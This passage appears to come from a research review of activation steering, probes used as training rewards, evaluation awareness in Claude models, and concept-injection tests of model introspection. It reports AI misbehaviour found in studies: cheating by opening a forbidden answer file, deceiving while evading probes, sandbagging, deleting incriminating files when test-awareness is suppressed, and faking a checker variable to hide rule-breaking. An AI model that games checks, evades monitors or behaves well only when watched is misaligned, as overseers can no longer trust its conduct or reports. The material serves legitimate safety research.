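The first is how closely the individual differences agree. Each training question gives a difference between the latent states for its two answers, and the mean difference is the average of these. If two questions give (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with it. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.45. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual differences had high cosines with the average.

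Groups were also harder to steer when they overlapped heavily along the line through their means, even if a different line could separate them. Braun measured separation along this line as the gap between the means relative to the spread within each group, which is the quantity that the Fisher discriminant maximises.

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The different prompts produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions worked about equally well on average, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the difficulty often comes from how the model represents the behaviour. Braun attributes this to a single direction being a poor approximation for some behaviours.

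A researcher can compute both predictors before steering, so they are useful as an early warning. The evidence comes from one model choosing between two fixed answers, so it may not apply to free text. The predictors also describe only the training examples, and earlier work reviewed by Braun found that steering often stops working when the prompt changes.

Bajwa and Poesio's results are an example of such a failure. They steered the model towards treating a situation as high-stakes, and a language model rated how strongly each response did so, from 1 to 10. On messages like those in the training data, the strongest push along the mean difference raised the average rating from 4.1 to 7.5. On real conversations, it raised the average only from 1.7 to 2.4. Each average covers 24 responses, and no one compared the ratings with human ratings.

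### When the probe's score becomes a training reward

So far, only the data have changed. If developers reward a model for getting a low score from a probe, the model itself changes, and the probe may stop working on it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues studied this at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining and training models through their internal states, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

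Training can lower the score in two ways. The model can produce fewer outputs of the kind that the probe flags, which is the aim. It can also change its latent states so that the same output gets a lower score. Both appear in the gradient of the average score, which training follows downhill:

gradient = average of [s · ∇log p] + average of [∇s]

Here s is the probe's score for an output, p is the probability that the model produces that output, and ∇ is the change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. The part with p makes high-scoring outputs rarer. The part with ∇s lowers the probe's score for the same output. Developers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number during training. The latent states may still drift as the weights change, but training no longer pushes them directly towards states that the probe misses.

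In one experiment, Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models opened the file almost every time after ordinary training, but almost never after training that used a probe to penalise cheating. The effect carried over to chess problems, where the penalised model looked at the answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 99% for the model trained without the penalty. It is easy to record whether a model opened a file without using the probe, so this is good evidence that the behaviour changed and not just the probe's score.

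When the researchers trained the model with the gradient passing through the probe's score, the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating, even though the model cheated less. A new linear probe fitted on the trained model could detect cheating again.

Fel and colleagues describe three things that can happen to a property when a model is trained against a probe, and different probes can distinguish these outcomes.

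| What happens to the property | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moves to another direction | Fails | Works | Works |
| It takes a nonlinear form | Fails | Fails | Works |
| It disappears from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

They observed all three in an image classifier trained to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, every land bird was in front of land and every water bird was in front of water, so the classifier could tell them apart using the background alone. The researchers penalised it for relying on the direction that represented the background. When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the network gradually came to represent the background along a new one. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps kept the penalty up to date and raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from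 about 85% to 95%.

The nonlinear case arose with LEACE, an existing method that hides a property from linear probes by giving both groups the same average state. Equal averages can leave the information in place. For example, suppose the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to pictures with water, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to pictures with land. Both groups average (0, 0), and no weighted sum separates them, but the product of the two entries is 1 for water and −1 for land. In the classifier, the original linear probe fell to an AUROC of 0.44 after LEACE and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, the linear probes worked again, so the network had turned the information back into a form it could easily use.

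In language models, the damage was usually milder. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of better and worse answers while penalising its reliance on a direction for sycophancy. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still separated the examples perfectly. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, computing the reward from a frozen copy of the original model made answers less harmful, at the same level of usefulness, than continually updating the probe did. It also left harmfulness easier to detect.

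These results come from the company that developed the method, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* also reports that a probe used to reduce hallucinations still worked as a monitor after training. But other training can make a probe fail without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect. Kumar describes 2025 work in which Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for deceptive outputs that received low probe scores. The scores fell to chance while the models continued to deceive.

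Researchers need a reference measurement to tell whether a lower score means better behaviour. They also need new labelled examples from the trained model to refit the probe. If the behaviour has become rare, they may have to provoke it to get enough examples, which creates another distribution shift when the refitted probe is used on ordinary outputs.

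## Can steering test claims about a model's conduct and inner state?

Readers cannot tell from a model's output alone why it behaved well, or whether what it wrote about its own state is true. Steering can partly test both. Researchers can suppress the model's internal representations of being tested and check whether it still behaves well. They can test a self-report by adding a known direction to the latent state and asking the model what it notices.

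### Suppressing the signs of a test

Developers test models by giving them chances to misbehave, such as a chance to delete incriminating files. A model that passes may behave the same way everywhere, or it may behave well only because it has recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

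The method has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test. For example, one prompt says that the assistant is undergoing testing, and the other that it is having a conversation.
2. Subtract the latent states for the second kind of prompt from those for the first. The result is a direction v for "this is a test".
3. Repeat the behavioural tests while steering away from the direction: h′ = h − αv.
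4. Count the harmful actions, and count how often the model's text mentions a test.
5. Do the same with control directions that have nothing to do with tests.

If harmful actions increase with the edit but not with the control directions, the good behaviour probably depended on something v represents. If they don't increase, the model may behave well whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated, or the edit may have left some of its evaluation awareness in place.

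Subtracting a fixed amount along v differs from removing the direction to test whether it is necessary. Suppose ordinary conversations have a component of 0 along v and an obvious test has a component of 4. Subtracting 4 brings the obvious test to 0, like an ordinary conversation. But a subtler test with a component of 1 ends up at −3, outside the ordinary range. The model may then respond to this unusual state rather than to the absence of a test.

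### Does a probe detect a test or a style of prompt?

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for such a direction in Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model whether it was being evaluated and inserted "yes" or "no" as its answer. Their main probe was the difference between the model's mean states at the two answers. They then used the probe to separate prompts typical of tests from prompts typical of ordinary use, averaging its score over each prompt's tokens.

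| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random probes | 0.517 |

Neither length nor special characters explains the probe's score. But the researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts they used to calculate the reported AUROC, and tested the random probes only at that layer. This favours the mean difference over the random probes, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

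A more serious concern is that the probe may detect benchmark style. Prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it misclassified some real users' maths questions that looked like benchmark problems. It also classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading test as tests, 81% of those in Roleplaying, and 37% of those in AI Liar. The last two are the datasets Bajwa and Poesio used for their deception probes. These figures suggest that many deception tests look artificial, but they don't show that the model behaves differently as a result.

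To look for an effect on behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues used sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the model scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. They measured how much of this loss an edit could reverse:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5%, or about two percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed recovered 83%. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. Much of that gain may therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

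Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use the probes' directions to sandbag on these questions. That is plausible, because the prompt told the model to do badly, so it didn't need to recognise a test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that changes its behaviour because it has recognised one.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a clearer effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering three layers along a direction that separates evaluation from deployment changed the results of three tasks, and random directions of matching size reproduced none of the changes. The steering also modestly lowered general accuracy.

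The same work shows why asking a model whether it is being tested can mislead. Rewriting the prompts pushed Gemma 2 9B's answers below chance, but a logistic regression fitted on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which covers six open-weight models, also measures the latent state separately from the text, using a probe for the first and another language model to judge whether the second mentions a test.

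### What changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* applies the method to a commercial model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, published with the model. Anthropic had noticed that features for fake or fictional content became more active on safety tests as training progressed. It chose ten such sparse-autoencoder features and four directions derived from pairs of prompts, and suppressed them one at a time at every token.

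The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The table also gives results for two smaller tests and for the older model Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Responses that mention a test, no edit | Harmful actions, no edit | Harmful actions, signal suppressed | Harmful actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
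| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The 8–9% rate comes from the most effective of the 14 directions. Most of the others produced rates of 0–5%, and in a test with 100 prompts, 1% is a single response. All 14 reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Ten random features of the same length as the chosen features reduced these mentions less and produced no harmful actions.

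This control is good evidence that the content of the chosen features matters. It is weaker evidence for the directions derived from pairs of prompts. Anthropic did not scale those to a common length, so a stronger effect from one of them could be partly due to a larger change in the model's activations.

In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has shared company secrets with students and could delete the evidence before an inspection. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction associated with being tested, the model deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of the test contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering, so steering may have damaged its reasoning.

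Another possible confound is that a direction might combine awareness of a test with ethical behaviour, so suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but says it can't rule this out.

It also looked for the effect without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance. Because the model wasn't steered, this evidence avoids the problem of unnatural states. It suggests that these features account for little of the variation in behaviour.

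Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It adds that this doesn't require a deceptive strategy, since noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Suppressing this awareness affected the earlier version more, and its rate of harmful actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic therefore attributes part of the improvement during training to evaluation awareness and part to better behaviour in general.

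### Two readings of the result for Opus 4.6

Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a version with better controls. Like the steering vectors being tested, the control vectors were differences between paired prompts, but the prompts had irrelevant content, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic steered every layer with a vector about a tenth as long as the average state at the middle layer. Stronger steering began to produce garbled or otherwise unusual text.

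The main test was an automated audit, in which one language model puts another through many scenarios and the second model's conduct is scored. Of the four directions for evaluation awareness, only the one that contrasts testing with conversation had a clear effect. Suppressing it reduced mentions of a test and moderately increased harmful behaviour, to a rate above that of unsteered Opus 4.5 but below that of unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

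The increase came mostly from cooperating with users who wanted to misuse the model and from obeying harmful system prompts. Blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, sycophancy and helping to deceive users all stayed near zero. The edit didn't change scores on a biology test, so Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging there.

Anthropic offers two possible explanations for the rise in misuse. The model may behave well partly because it recognises the test, in which case it would help with misuse more often in real use. Or it may use suspicion of a test as one way to recognise misuse, in which case the edit removed a cue that would still work outside tests.

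If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests in the audit and 85% when the direction is suppressed, the two interpretations lead to different predictions.

| | Hidden dependence on the test | Loss of a cue for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Real harmful requests | Rarely activate the direction | Activate it about as much as test requests do |
| Refusals in real use | Fall towards 85% | Stay near 95% |
| Suppressing the direction in real use | Changes little | Lowers refusals |

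The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which reading is right. A researcher could measure the direction on real misuse attempts that match the test requests in topic and severity, then rerun the real requests with the direction suppressed. Both readings could also be partly right, if some real requests look contrived and others don't.

To examine how much awareness of being tested remained after steering in the blackmail test, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's latent states in words. Steering almost eliminated open mentions of a test. Unspoken awareness also fell substantially but remained fairly common, so the low rate of blackmail doesn't show how the model would act if it had no suspicion at all. The blogger's summary that steering "forces all the awareness underground" is too strong,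 because unspoken awareness fell too.

The rate of unspoken awareness is uncertain. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the oracle's description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. If the oracle mentioned one by mistake for 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ or about 64% of responses without awareness would be counted as aware. The drop in the rate after steering is more informative than the rate itself, as long as steering doesn't change how often the oracle makes this mistake.

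### Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three new directions: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As before, suppressing the directions led to fewer mentions of a test and a moderate rise in harmful behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Harmful behaviour was still less frequent than in unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Deception rose slightly, but no response scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

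The direction for behaving differently when observed is harder to interpret than the ones used for Sonnet 4.5, because its prompts also refer to good and bad behaviour. They describe an agent that changes its conduct when nobody is watching. Suppressing this direction may therefore alter the model's representation of misconduct as well as its recognition of a test.

Anthropic also compared two ways of reading awareness from the latent state, a mean-difference probe and a tool similar to the activation oracle. Their results agreed only weakly, and Anthropic calls the probe somewhat noisy. In 465 transcripts from internal use of its coding assistant, the tool detected awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. This suggests that ordinary coding rarely looks like a test to the model. It doesn't settle the question about misuse, because the rate could be higher in real situations with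 higher stakes, as Anthropic notes.

In one training task, the instructions ruled out macros, but the model used them and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The tool's descriptions of the latent states referred to tricking a checker, an idea that did not appear in the model's text. Anthropic did not test whether this internal signal caused the behaviour, so the example shows only that the tool could find the signal.

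Evaluation awareness remains common in the models released in June 2026. Anthropic reports significant rates of it in Claude Mythos 5, though the model's text doesn't always express it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models did, that its latent states largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on its behaviour have been modest. Frequent awareness alone doesn't show that a model's good behaviour depends on it.

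None of these experiments used a model for which the right answer was known in advance. If developers trained one model to behave well only in tests and another to behave well everywhere, they could check whether suppression distinguishes the two. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work on models trained to act differently under evaluation, and Anthropic took some of its prompts for Opus 4.6 from research by Hua and colleagues.

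### Planting a concept and asking about it

Concept injection tests self-reports by adding a direction that represents a known concept to the model's latent state. Because the researchers know which concept they added, they can check whether the model's report matches it.

The method comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first released in October 2025. It works as follows:

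1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record its latent state just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average state for other words. The result is a direction for bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add a multiple of the direction at one layer while the model processes the question and answers.
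5. Repeat without an injection to count false alarms.

Lindsey tested 50 randomly chosen words and counted a response as introspection only if the model both claimed to detect an injection and named the right concept. The models sometimes succeeded, but this doesn't show whether detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on the same ability. A model could notice that something is wrong without being able to tell what.

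Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They varied the layer and strength of the injection and averaged the rates over strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detected an injection, worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
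| Named the concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The percentages are less certain than they look. They leave out garbled and irrelevant responses, which strong injections often cause. The researchers also kept only strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more, which raises the average for Llama. Because so few trials had no injection, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

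### Are detecting and naming separate abilities?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something unusual has happened but have little access to what it was. On this account, a model names the right concept mainly because steering makes it likely to talk about that concept. The wrong guesses fit this account well because they tend to be common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the injection. If the model had partial access to the content, an injection of "bread" might lead to guesses such as "flour". When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%.

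They also tried to change naming without changing detection. In one experiment, they replaced the model's earlier reply, normally "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread." At the layers with the largest gains, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8% and its detection from 22.7% to 34.1%. Naming improved more than detection at every layer in both models. This is only moderate evidence that naming and detection are separate abilities, because the inserted word is a direct hint about which concept to name but not about whether one was injected.

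In another experiment, the injection stopped before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection had been at a middle or late layer. Mentions didn't fall significantly at the earlier layers, which include those where other controls give the best evidence that Qwen really detects injections. Detection and mentions therefore separate most clearly at layers where the evidence for real detection is weaker.

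Timing further supports this at those earlier layers. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. In many responses, the claim to have detected something was clear from the first token. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's influential 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened and then invent an explanation. If detection ignores content, the models should report detecting a random direction about as often as a concept direction of the same length.

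### Does the model notice anything?

A sceptic can reply that an injected direction changes a model's output whether or not the model detects it. Injecting the direction for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any answer, so an answer that names bread is weak evidence that the model detected the injection. The injection may also make "yes" more likely, which would look like detection. Trials without an injection can't rule out this bias, because the injection is what would cause it.

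*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this bias in the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It compared how much an injection raised the model's preference for "yes" on the question about detecting a thought and on questions whose answer is clearly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The preference rose equally on both, so the general shift toward "yes" explained the whole apparent detection.

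This comparison has to use the model's scores, not just its answers. Suppose that, before the injection, the score for "yes" is 4 points below the score for "no" on the detection question and 8 points below it on the question about breathing. An injection that raises the score for "yes" by 3 points on both questions increases the probability of "yes" from 2% to 27% on the first, but only from 0.03% to 0.7% on the second. Someone who counted only answers would see many more detections and miss the general bias toward "yes".

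For the larger models, Lederman and Mahowald used several controls.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The edit favours "yes" on any question | Ask questions whose answer is clearly no | Little general bias |
| The edit favours "yes" on questions about injections | Ask whether another model has received one | As many "yes" answers at many layers, fewer at others |
| The edit favours strange claims | Ask Qwen whether it feels as if it has hands, or whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow | "Yes" in 29% and 16.3% of cases at one of the better settings |
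| The model notices an odd word in its own text | Insert the concept word without an injection | No false alarms |

The results for strange claims show that much of the apparent detection could be bias. At the layer where Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of cases, it appeared to detect injections in 53.9%. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for one strength and the second is an average. But if the bias is equally strong on both questions, detection accounts for only about 25 percentage points.

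They also examined trials in which the models said they had detected nothing, passing the intermediate states directly to the output layer. In the middle layers, injections often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and later layers then lowered those odds. On questions whose answer is clearly no, injections made "yes" less likely. This is better evidence against a general bias toward "yes" than the count of answers, because it would reveal shifts too small to change an answer. It doesn't rule out a bias specific to questions about injected thoughts.

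Stopping the injection before the answer reduces its direct effect on the model's words but doesn't remove it, because a transformer can still read the edited states of earlier tokens. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) also generated no text while the edit was active, and found that the stored states still contained information about which concept from a list the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this information persists but reply that the model may not recognise it as an injected thought, and that it could influence word choice as any other context does.

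A better test would ask a question where a bias towards "yes" doesn't help. For example, a researcher could inject a concept into one of five sentences and ask the model which one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A bias towards particular positions could still help, so the researcher would have to vary which sentence receives the injection.

Results also depend on the layer and steering strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, mostly at the layer and strength with the highest rate of introspection. That is reasonable for studying how detection works, but the results can't show how often a model's reports are accurate in general.

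Even reliable detection of injections would be little evidence that a model's ordinary self-reports are accurate. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to injections and note that other mechanisms may matter for, say, a model's knowledge of its preferences. An injection is a large, artificial change, and a model may report it because the state is unusual. A closer test would swap in activations from a run in which the model was reading about bread, which would keep the edited state more like a real one. If the model reports injections but not these swaps, it has something like a detector for unusual states, which is no reason to trust its reports about ordinary ones.
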